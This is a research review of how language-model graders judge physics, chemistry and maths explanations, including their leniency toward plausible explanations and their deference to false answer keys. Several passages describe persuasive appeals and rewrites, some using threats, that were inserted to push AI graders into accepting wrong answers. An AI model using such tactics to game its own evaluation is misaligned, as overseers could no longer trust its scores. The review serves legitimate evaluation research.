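Recognising a mechanism might be easier than writing one, and it is closer to what a grader does. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition with 1,180 multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a molecule or reaction and names an observed effect, such as resistance to oxidation. The four options are similar in tone and attribute the effect to different features, all of which are actually present. The best of 12 models chose the explanation supported by the source paper on 78.6 percent of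 the questions.

On a subset of 600 questions, 71.4 percent of that model's errors came from choosing the wrong cause, rather than from misreading the picture or not knowing the chemistry. Some questions may be debatable, since for 6 percent of the subset, fewer than five of eight experts picked the official answer before seeing the paper. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but a grader without a reference answer faces much the same choice when it has to decide whether a plausible mechanism is the real one.

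### Full marks for wrong physics

Few published cases show a model grader giving an explanation a high mark and a specialist giving it a low one. None of the chemistry and materials studies above can provide one, because none has a model and a specialist mark the same written explanation. In *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics, experts marked 800 answers that model graders had also scored. In the one disagreement described in detail, the model grader was stricter than the expert. GPT-5.2 gave half credit to a step in an entropy calculation that the expert considered fully correct.

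The clearest cases of over-credit come from Yeadon and colleagues, who searched 1,151 school and textbook questions for answers that got full marks from all five model graders and zero from the human markers. They found 13 when the graders had no reference solution. All 13 were short numerical answers by GPT-3.5 to one-mark questions, so they are weak evidence about long explanations. Measuring how long explanations affect a grader requires controlled tests.

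One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool that is 28.0 metres long, 8.5 metres wide and 1.8 metres deep. GPT-3.5 answered 4,198,320 newtons, which is the weight of the water. It equals the water pressure, 1,000 × 9.8 × 1.8 = 17,640 pascals, times the area of 238 square metres. But the air above the pool also presses down, and the water transmits that pressure to the bottom. Atmospheric pressure is about 101,000 pascals, nearly six times the pressure from the water, so the total force is about 28 million newtons. GPT-3.5's arithmetic is correct, but its answer leaves out 85 percent of the force. A grader could defend the answer only by taking "total force" to mean the force from the water alone.

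Another question involves subtler physics. It asks how much water a man evaporates if he eats 3,000 kilocalories and loses half of that energy through evaporation. The textbook answer is 2.59 kilograms, and GPT-3.5 gave 2.76. Its answer is close to the result of using the energy needed to evaporate water at its boiling point, about 2.26 million joules per kilogram. Sweat evaporates at around skin temperature, where each kilogram takes about 2.4 million joules, so the same energy evaporates less water. If GPT-3.5 made this mistake, it used a real constant under the wrong conditions, much as the argon student used a real principle.

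When the prompt included the official solution, the 13 cases fell to 2. In one, the graders accepted a vague suggestion for comparing a hot-water bottle fairly with a heated seed pack. The other is about a host who pushes a cork 2 centimetres wide into a full jug of wine. The official answer is a force of 5,760 newtons, and GPT-3.5's answer was about 5,882, or 2 percent higher. Yeadon and colleagues call GPT-3.5's derivation physically incorrect because it finds the extra force on the base of the jug instead of the force on the cork.

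The five graders probably did not over-credit GPT-3.5's answer. A force of 5,760 newtons on such a small cork would mean a pressure of about 180 atmospheres, far more than anyone could produce by pushing in a cork. The same force on the much wider base of a jug would need only a few atmospheres. The official answer therefore makes more sense as the force on the base, which is what GPT-3.5 calculated.

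## Does a plausible explanation lead a grader to accept a wrong answer?

The surest way to test whether an explanation earns credit for a wrong answer is to keep the answer the same and change only the explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. Its test set, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), contains no physics derivations, so the size of the effect may differ in physics. But it separates the effect of the explanation from that of the answer, which the physics and chemistry studies above do not.

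### Changing only the explanation

GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen graders then judged each answer using the image and the question, but no reference answer. They chose one of four verdicts: definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Cai and colleagues count either "incorrect" verdict as a rejection.

Each grader judged the answer alone and with explanations of 80 to 100 words. For a plain justification, GPT-5.4 mini looked at the answer and explained why it was right. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning the model wrote while working out the answer. For the persuasive versions, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments or threats. For example, one question asks which country on a chart ends with the second-lowest GDP per capita, and the graders judge the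 answer "Ethiopia". The plain justification compares the lines at the right-hand edge of the chart. A persuasive version makes the same comparison but calls it a standard that "everyone would agree on".

| Average of 14 graders | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

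Even without an explanation, the graders accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they got only 52 percent right when they answered the questions themselves. Adding a plain justification lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, a drop of nearly a third.

Graders also reversed some confident rejections when an explanation was added. When a grader had rated a bare wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer with an explanation 36 to 39 percent of the time, and rated it "definitely correct" 23 percent of the time. Some of these changes could be random, since a grader may not give the same verdict twice. But with an empty explanation that supported no answer, only 10 percent of the "definitely incorrect" verdicts changed to acceptances.

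Deliberate persuasion reduced correct rejections of wrong answers no more than plain justification did. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections. When the rewriting model could see the image, threats lowered the correct rejection rate by 15.2 points and a dense, factual style lowered it by 14.4. Every persuasive version kept the evidence from the original reasoning, so the result shows only that rhetoric adds little to an existing argument.

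### More lenient or less accurate?

The explanations also made graders reject fewer correct answers, which is an improvement. The graders might have become better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they might only have become more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes between these possibilities.

The theory models a grader as scoring each answer by how well supported it seems and accepting every answer above some threshold. Correct answers score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so with any threshold the grader accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. *Discriminability*, written *d*′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores. The *decision criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both are measured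 in standard deviations, assuming the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. A negative *c* means that the threshold is below the midpoint and the grader is lenient.

Both numbers follow from the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects, $R_w$, and the share of correct answers that it rejects, $R_c$:

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(R_w) + z(R_c)\,]$$

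The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, and *z*(0.16) is about −1, because about 16 percent of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation below its average. The average rates above give these results:

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| $z(R_w)$ | −0.192 | −0.533 |
| $z(R_c)$ | −0.729 | −1.146 |
| Decision criterion, *c* | −0.46 | −0.84 |
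| Discriminability, *d*′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The criterion (*c*) drops by 0.38, while discriminability (*d*′) barely changes. A change in leniency alone would produce almost the same rejection rates. If *d*′ had stayed at 0.54 while *c* fell to −0.84, the graders would have rejected 28.4 percent of the wrong answers and 13.4 percent of the correct ones. Cai and colleagues observed 29.7 and 12.6 percent.

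Cai and colleagues calculated the criterion shift and the change in discriminability for each grader, then averaged each measure across graders. The average criterion shift was −0.39 (95 percent confidence interval −0.50 to −0.29). The average change in discriminability was +0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26), so a modest gain or loss is still possible. The evidence that graders shifted towards acceptance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that discriminability stayed the same.

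Graders accept more wrong answers when they see plain justifications, but their overall accuracy barely changes because they also accept more correct ones. Without explanations, the average grader rejects about 41 of the 96 wrong answers and accepts 64 of the 84 correct ones. With plain justifications, it rejects 29 and accepts 73, so its accuracy falls only from 58 to 57 percent. One grader, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall although the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8 to 10 points.

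GPT-5.4 mini answered 47 percent of these questions correctly. If its score were the share of answers that the average grader accepts, it would score about 67 percent with bare answers and 78 percent with the same answers plus plain justifications.

### Which part of the explanation matters

Cai and colleagues tested whether an explanation can lead graders to accept an answer just by being present or by using the right vocabulary. To test the first possibility, they used an empty explanation that begins "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors" and never mentions anything specific to the question. It made graders slightly stricter, raising the criterion by 0.08. To test the second, they used a mismatched explanation taken from another question in the same field, so a question about GDP might come with reasoning about Tajikistan's share of a disease burden.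 This made every grader stricter, and on average they rejected 74.5 percent of the wrong answers and 54.0 percent of the correct ones.

The graders evidently paid attention to what the explanations said, because they became more lenient only when an explanation supported the answer they were grading. A wrong answer about argon comes with this kind of support. But the mismatch test also shows that the graders gave the explanation too much weight, since irrelevant text doesn't make a correct answer less correct.

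The main test put the answer and the explanation in separate fields. Six of the graders also judged a single continuous response that ended with the answer, which is closer to how students write. In this format, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 percent of the scale, compared with about 14 percent when the fields were separate. Having these graders reason step by step before the verdict reduced the effect only to 10–12 percent, and made them more generous to wrong answers that had no explanation.

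### Two exceptions and some easy questions

The effect varied greatly between graders. When they saw an explanation, the rate at which they rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average for the eight open models, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters. It fell by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six commercial models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5 percent to 67.7 percent with a plain justification. Its criterion rose by almost the same amount with an empty explanation, so it seems to have responded to the presence of text and hardly at all to the support in it. The reasoning setting may also have contributed, since Cai and colleagues set every commercial grader to the least reasoning its maker allowed. That was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and none for the GPT models.

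GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 38.5 percent of wrong answers, up from 28.1 percent, and rejected fewer correct ones, so its discriminability improved by 0.50. More than half of that gain also appeared when the explanation was empty, which is hard to account for. On a separate set of 120 wrong answers about objects in everyday scenes, plain justifications lowered its correct rejection rate by about 4 points, so its resistance to plausible explanations may not be general. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell by less than 2 points on the same set.

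Cai and colleagues tested whether graders rely on explanations because they cannot answer the questions themselves. They chose 70 easy questions and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers. The graders answered 93 percent of these questions correctly on their own, and they rejected 84 percent of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation. Persuasive explanations, the only kind in this test, lowered that to about 77 percent. The drop is smaller than in the main test, so being able to answer the questions seems to help. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly and still accepted 14 percent of the wrong answers without an explanation and 20 percent with one. Like GPT-4 in the elementary logic example from Zheng and colleagues, it sometimes misgraded questions it could answer correctly.

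### Warnings in the prompt

Cai and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by adding one sentence to the prompt. They tested five such sentences on ten of the graders, using persuasive explanations.

| Sentence in the prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence, no explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| No added sentence, with explanation | 24.4% | 11.3% |
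| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Warning a grader about the explanation had almost no effect on average. The instruction to be conservative recovered 6 of the 16 lost points, but about three-quarters of that gain came from two small Gemma models. One of them, Gemma 3-12B, increased its rejection rate from 26 to 49 percent for wrong answers, but also from 10 to 25 percent for correct ones. Applied to the average rates, the formulas above give a rise in *c* from −0.95 to −0.79 and in *d*′ only from 0.52 to 0.55, so the instruction mostly moved the threshold back up.

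Telling graders to solve the problem first helped less here than in tests by Zheng and colleagues, where GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes after solving the problem in a separate call. But the prompt also told graders to output only their verdict, so they could not write out a solution, which makes this a weak test of solving first. More demanding remedies, such as training a grader on deliberately degraded science answers, might work better.

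Four people checked a sample of JUPE questions and judged the official answer correct in 93 percent of them, so a few of the answers labeled wrong may be right. Such errors would lower the correct rejection rate in every condition, but they could not easily produce the difference between conditions.

A more important limit for physics is that, in a question about an image, the explanation only describes evidence that is in the image. But a physics derivation contains steps that a grader can check, so seeing the explanation could help the grader find the mistake.

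### Long chains of reasoning

Text-only tests show that explanations can help a grader or badly mislead it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had ten models grade answers to trivia and mathematics questions, with and without the long reasoning behind each answer. The graders had no reference answer and gave no reasoning of their own, replying only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

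Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. The table converts some of their trivia results into shares of the wrong answers only.

| Model that wrote the answers | Grader | Wrong answers accepted, no reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% |
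| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught errors it would otherwise have missed when it graded with access to the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model. But it accepted five times as many wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, when it saw that model's reasoning as when it did not. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it is wrong. Qwen3-8B's reasoning may also have revealed doubts about its answers. For example, it answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958 but mentioned that some sources might say 1957, which was the reference answer. A capable grader can take such doubts as a reason to say "uncertain".

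DeepSeek's reasoning made the graders more lenient and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the formulas above, GPT-4o's discriminability fell from about 2.5 to 0.7 because it began accepting nearly all answers. The graders in JUPE started at only 0.54, so their discriminability had little room to fall. JUPE therefore doesn't show that explanations affect only the decision criterion.

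The results from mathematics, which is closer to physics, are mixed. The test set had 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to competition-style problems, all written by Qwen3-8B. Showing Qwen3-14B the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 34 to 87 percent. GPT-4o accepted 6 wrong answers with the reasoning and 1 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the reasoning but still accepted 54 percent of wrong answers, down from 70 percent. These graders are all well behind current models, and 70 wrong answers are too few for small differences to mean much.

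Tu and colleagues also disrupted the reasoning by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. With these at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18 percent of a set of trivia answers, down from 49 percent with the original reasoning. Since 45 percent of the answers were correct, it must have rejected at least 59 percent of the correct ones. With the same statements at the end, it accepted 39 percent. Tu and colleagues call this an effect of fluency, though each inserted sentence is fluent and the insertions instead make the whole less coherent. As with the mismatched explanations in JUPE, irrelevant text changed the verdict.

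### Appeals without an argument

Persuasion without an argument has a much smaller effect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. Fourteen graders scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added appeals such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly."

The most effective appeal was a claim that the solution matched reasoning the grader had approved before. In the main comparison of four graders, it raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and benchmark. The average rise in those 22 cases was 3.55 percent, or roughly an eighth of a mark. The largest rise for any single appeal was 8 percent, from 3.88 to 4.19, with GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Some appeals lowered scores. For example, GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six benchmarks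 when solutions included a claim that most people agreed with them.

Hwang and colleagues also tried two defences on one grader, Qwen 2.5 14B. Telling it to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to strengthen the appeals, because the grader often repeated their persuasive language in its own justification.

The scores that faulty solutions received without any appeals may be a bigger concern. GPT-4o gave them between 2.6 and 3.3 marks out of 5 on average, and GPT-3.5 gave them between 3.9 and 4.4. Some of this may be fair partial credit, since a solution with one arithmetic slip can be mostly right. But these marks were many times larger than any increase from the appeals.

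### Agreement between graders

If several graders share a bias toward plausible text, adding more of them will not expose it. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade responses by 32 models to 100 writing tasks, with repeats at different levels of randomness, for a total of 105,600 gradings. The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but their marks for individual responses had a correlation of only 0.72.

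One response was a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. Both praised its professional presentation but missed that the whole plan depended on for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren, which China had banned in 2021. This flaw is the business equivalent of a physically unsupported explanation. Song and colleagues then had the graders recall relevant knowledge and write their own criteria before marking. Claude's mark fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini's mark stayed at 9.9.

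Song and colleagues conclude that the graders' original agreement came largely from shared surface cues, such as formatting and a confident tone. The pitch is a good example, but the wider evidence is less clear. Agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's responses when the graders recalled knowledge first. But by then each grader was also using its own criteria, and Song and colleagues found that sharing only the headings of a rubric accounts for 62 percent of the agreement between graders. They also had no human marks for these responses, so they couldn't check which graders were right.

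OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compares the marks that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave to psychology exam essays with the official marks from human markers. The sample was 761 essays by 125 students at three British universities, according to the University of Cambridge. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences or used a wider range of words. These relationships were small but statistically significant in the models' marks, and negligible in the human marks. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human markers.

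This is only a correlation, because nobody changed the essays. Students who write more, or with a wider vocabulary, may also know more psychology, and the models could have been giving marks for that knowledge. The human marks don't rule this out, because examiners' judgements vary, which weakens any link between their marks and the features of an essay. A direct test would be to lengthen an essay without improving its content and have the same models mark both versions.

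## Does the grader check the physics or compare the answer with the key?

In the tests by Cai and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues, the graders had no reference answer, or key, to compare with a persuasive explanation. A grader that has a key can work through the physics and use the key as a check, or it can skip the physics and see whether the answer matches. Both methods usually lead to the same mark when the key is right, but to different marks when it is wrong.

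Yeadon and colleagues used false keys in part of their Durham study, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 as the graders. They also averaged the five marks for each answer and call the rounded average the committee's mark.

### A corrupted solution

The graders marked the 771 exam questions without a key, so these results serve as a baseline. The questions come from ten university modules and are typically worth three to six marks each. The people who set them also marked the answers. The committee's marks differed from the setters' by 22 percent of the available marks on average, and the rank-order agreement between the two was 0.70.

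Official solutions exist for the 1,151 school and textbook questions, which are mostly worth one or two marks. Three people marked each answer, and the majority view became the human mark. The model graders then marked every answer with no solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made each false solution from the correct one by flipping a sign, introducing a factor of ten, doubling the main number, replacing a zero with another value or switching the multiple-choice option.

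The table gives the committee's average error as a fraction of the available marks. The last column is an estimate from the other two.

| Solution in the prompt | All 1,151 answers | The 652 answers with full human marks | The other 499 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.079 | about 0.19 |
| Correct | 0.083 | 0.084 | about 0.08 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.474 | about 0.11 |

Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the graders follow the key instead of checking the physics. In the most extreme cases, all five graders gave zero to five answers to multi-mark questions that human markers had given full marks, because the answers did not match the false solution.

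The prompt explains part of this. It included instructions to compare the answer with the solution and to be "strict about what earns credit". It allowed different methods, but that doesn't help an answer with the opposite sign from the key. A grader that solved the problem, saw that the key was wrong and followed its instructions anyway would give the same marks as one that never considered the physics.

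The graders did not follow the key completely either. If they had only compared answers with the corrupted key, they would have withheld most of the marks for fully correct answers, at least where the corrupted number or option mattered. The committee withheld 47 percent of those marks, and the individual models withheld between 29 and 60 percent.

The damage also came almost entirely from under-crediting answers. The other 499 answers had earned only about 9 percent of their marks from the human markers, so a grader that misjudges them is usually too generous. On these answers, the committee did better with a false key than with no key, probably because having any key made it stricter. The test could hardly have shown much over-credit from a false key, because that requires a wrong answer to happen to match the key, which is rare. In the swimming pool question, for example, changing the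 key by a factor of ten would turn the correct 28 million newtons into 2.8 million, but GPT-3.5's answer of 4.2 million would still be wrong.

Rank-order agreement was lower with the false solution than with the correct one, falling from 0.885 to 0.719 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.885 to 0.772 for the committee. Yeadon and colleagues take the remaining agreement to mean that the graders could still tell good answers from bad ones. That may be right, but a grader that only compared texts would also rank the correct answers higher. A solution with one flipped sign still has the right units, the right formula and most of the right working, so it resembles a correct answer more than a wrong one.

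A small pilot suggests that reasoning before marking leads a grader to check some of the physics. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to reason step by step before giving its mark, its error with the false key fell from 0.369 to 0.253, still more than twice its error of 0.108 when it reasoned without a key. A related DeepSeek model designed to reason at length had an error of 0.391 with a false key, no better than DeepSeek-V3.2 in the basic setup, although its error without a key was the lowest of the three setups.

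GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to these structured questions, because Yeadon and colleagues had no student scripts they could use and newer models would have got nearly everything right. Students make different mistakes and use the methods their course taught them, so the agreement figures are best read as an upper limit for student work.

Averaging the marks of five graders did little to improve accuracy. Without an answer key, Gemini 3 Pro alone had a smaller error than the average. The spread of the five marks was more useful, at least on the school and textbook questions. If a human correctly re-marked the 20 percent of answers on which the graders disagreed most, the error on the rest would be 0.065, about half the original. This works much less well on the exam questions, and it can't catch a mistake that all five graders share, such as the 13 wrong numerical answers to which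 every grader gave full marks.

### A key that agrees with a wrong answer

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested the case where a false key matches a wrong answer. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but a false step in the reasoning.

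Eight models then read each solution and reported whether it contained an error and where the first one was. They did not give marks, and a grader that finds an error may still give credit. But the prompt addressed the main weakness of the earlier study with an instruction to find the first false step, "not merely to check whether the final answer matches", and a warning that a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

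When the models had a correct answer key, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, it fell by 8 points, which could be chance. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every answer that differed from the key would have scored 0.888, better than the average model.

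Only two of those 24 solutions had a flaw in the argument for the answer itself. Part of one question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The solution's answer was "down", and its reason was that the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass. Comparing the answer with the key cannot expose this kind of flaw, but two examples are far too few to measure how often graders miss it.

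Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues then changed only the key. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they replaced the true key with the solution's own wrong answer. Seven models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true key and 39 points less often than with no key. Among the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84 percent of the solutions with no key and 27 percent with the false key, and Claude Fable 5's rate fell from 83 to 19 percent.

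The models also passed solutions whose errors they had already located. In 177 cases, a model with no key had correctly identified the first false step. It passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true key, but in 98 when given the matching false key.

The reverse swap paired a sound solution with a key taken from another model's wrong answer. Flags rose by 58 points, and 83 percent of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the reasoning, not the conclusion. A reader of those reports would think the grader had checked the derivation and found a mistake.

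This is much stronger evidence of deference than the earlier marking study, because the grader was not told to compare the solution with the key. The instructions did say that the key was "known correct", which gives a grader some reason to doubt a solution that disagrees with it, but less reason to ignore a step it had correctly identified as false. False keys also occur outside experiments. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit that found incorrect reference solutions among other benchmark errors.

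### Graders that overrule the key

On simple factual questions, many graders do the opposite. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones of the same type and had 13 models grade sentence-length answers, half of which agreed with the original reference and half with the replacement. The graders were supposed to follow whichever reference they were given, so following a false key counted as correct grading.

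On SciQ, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's grades agreed with the supplied reference for 98.5 percent of answers when the references were the originals and 49.8 percent when they were randomly chosen false ones. A grader that rejected everything would score 50 percent. Since the largest drop was for answers that matched the false reference, GPT-4o probably accepted an answer only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. When it reasoned step by step, the gap between the two scores widened from 49 to 66 points, so it must have accepted many true answers that contradicted the false reference. The test counts those grades as errors even though the answers were true.

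GPT-5 mostly followed the key it was given, with 97.6 percent on the original references and 95.3 percent on the false ones. GPT-4o's results differed, so deference to the key varies between models, and a newer model may follow a false key more closely.

The type of question probably matters too. A model can recall a fact from school science directly, but it has to calculate the force on the bottom of a pool, and a grader that outputs only a number has little room to write out the steps. Lee and colleagues found that graders were least likely to follow a false reference answer on facts that never change and most likely to follow one on facts that change quickly, which fits this explanation. None of their tests involved a calculation with several steps, so they do not show how graders treat derivations.

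### Plots and essays

Some work has no answer key, including the plots in the Durham study. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro graded 1,400 plots that students and language models had made for 14 programming tasks in a laboratory course. Each model received the plot and the notebook leading up to it, and scored the plot from 0 to 5 for scientific correctness and clarity. The models' rank-order agreement with the human markers was between 0.84 and 0.91. Gemini's total for a set of 14 plots was off by 4.2 marks out of 70, while pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks.

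A grader can judge most of what makes a good plot, such as sensible axes, units and labels, without tracing a physical mechanism. Ranking was also easier because the set mixed students' and models' plots. Human markers gave the students' work an average of 64.3 out of 70 and the models' work 40.7, so a grader could get much of the order right just by separating the two groups.

The results for essays were very different. Yeadon and colleagues had 60 scripts, each with five short essays on topics such as the history and philosophy of physics. They set five aside as examples and had the models mark the other 55, first with no guidance, then with a guide to the course content, and finally with the guide and the five marked examples.

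| Guidance | Average mark | Committee's error (out of 100) | Committee's rank-order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Content guide | 53.6 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guide and marked examples | 64.0 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

With the examples, the models came close to the human average of 66.3, and the committee's error was less than half the 6.8 marks by which two human markers differed on average. But the models were no better at telling strong scripts from weak ones.

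The five essays given marks in reverse order of merit show how this can happen. Their marker gets the average and spread right but the ranking backwards, with an average error of 4.8 marks. A marker who gives every essay the true average of 16, without reading any of them, has an average error of only 2.4. A grader can therefore have a small error just because it has learned where marks usually fall.

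The examples in the Durham prompt made it easy for a grader to learn to give every script a similar mark. They ranged from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the scripts, but their average marks went only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, or 61 to 71 out of 100. If the scripts' marks follow a bell curve with that spread, a grader that gave every script 66 would be off by about 2.4 marks on average, less than the committee's 3.2.

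The human marks were a poor standard for ranking, however. The average correlation between two of the five human markers was 0.054, which is close to no agreement. Averaging several markers helps, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If *r* is the correlation between two markers, the reliability of an average over *k* of them is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.054 between markers, the average of five markers has a reliability of about 0.22. A perfect judge of quality could expect to correlate with that average at no more than the square root of this, about 0.47. The models' correlations were well below that maximum, but the correlation between human markers is so uncertain that the true maximum could be zero. The essay results show that a model given marked examples can produce a convincing average mark without any ability to rank essays, but they can't show that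 models are worse than people at judging physics essays.

When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the scripts repeatedly, its rankings were consistent, agreeing with one another at 0.82 to 0.85, but they barely agreed with the human ranking. Nobody has established what its rankings were based on.

### Keywords and wording

*Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024), a study from the University of Georgia, also found that marked examples can teach a grader the wrong marking rules. The researchers had Mixtral-8x7B, a model now long out of date, write the rules by which it would mark each of 12 middle-school science questions, and a program compared these with rules written by experts. The match was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 when Mixtral was given the experts' rules for the other 11 questions. It fell to 0.35 when Mixtral was also given a few graded student answers without reasons for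 the grades.

When Mixtral was given the graded answers, its rules tended to list topics instead of relationships. For a question on why heating water changes how its molecules move, one rule was "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating." A student can satisfy that rule without knowing that the molecules speed up. Xiaoming Zhai, the study's corresponding author, calls this "over-inferring" in the University of Georgia's account of the study. A student mentions a rise in temperature, and the grader credits the student with understanding what the particles do.

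Mixtral graded almost as accurately with the keyword rules as with the better rules, marking 48.4 percent of answers correctly compared with 49.4 percent. With no rules it managed about 35 percent, which is close to guessing. Wu and colleagues point out that students who use the right words usually have the right idea. Looking for keywords therefore reduces accuracy little on ordinary answers, but it would fail with students who have learned to supply the words alone. Wu and colleagues inferred this shortcut from the rules Mixtral wrote, which may not be how it actually marks.

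More recent evidence suggests that AI scoring gives weakly worded answers too little credit. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, used 116 answers by German 14- and 15-year-olds to a question about two astronauts whose radio fails and who can hear each other only when their helmets touch. A good answer explains that sound can't cross empty space but can travel through the helmets. An expert scored each answer for physics and separately for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling. GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and nine trained scoring programs then scored the physics.

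GPT-4.1 scored answers too low 23 percent of the time and too high 4.5 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini scored them too low 15 percent of the time and too high 10.6 percent of the time. All 11 systems were more likely to underrate answers with weaker language, although the link was statistically significant in only five. Better language made overrating more likely in only two systems, both built on a language model specialised in science education.

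These are correlations from a single question, and the answers averaged 35 words. Even the best-written answers are far less polished than the explanations language models produce, so the study is a weak test of whether fluent writing can hide bad physics. But it suggests that a grader can mark students down for their wording even when its prompt contains the experts' scoring scheme for the physics.

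## When a grader notices an error, does it take off marks?

A grader that notices an error does not always lower the mark. It has to find the error, judge how serious it is and deduct enough points, and it can fail at any of these steps. For example, a grader could correctly write that the argon student confused total pressure with partial pressure, but treat this as a slip in a sound use of Le Chatelier's principle and award 8 points out of 10, which is much too high.

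### A "Major Error" that cost three points

The most direct evidence comes from school mathematics. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts marked them with a step-by-step rubric. Four models then used the same rubric to mark transcripts of these answers, analysing the steps before giving a score. The models also marked 224 answers that other models wrote to the same problems.

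| Grader | Student answers: exact agreement with the expert | Student answers: off by 2 points or more | Model-written answers: off by 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Two points usually correspond to a substantial step in the solution. When a second person re-marked 50 of the student answers, the two human marks never differed by that much. With only 50 answers, the true rate of such differences could be as high as 6 percent, but that is far below the rate for any of the models.

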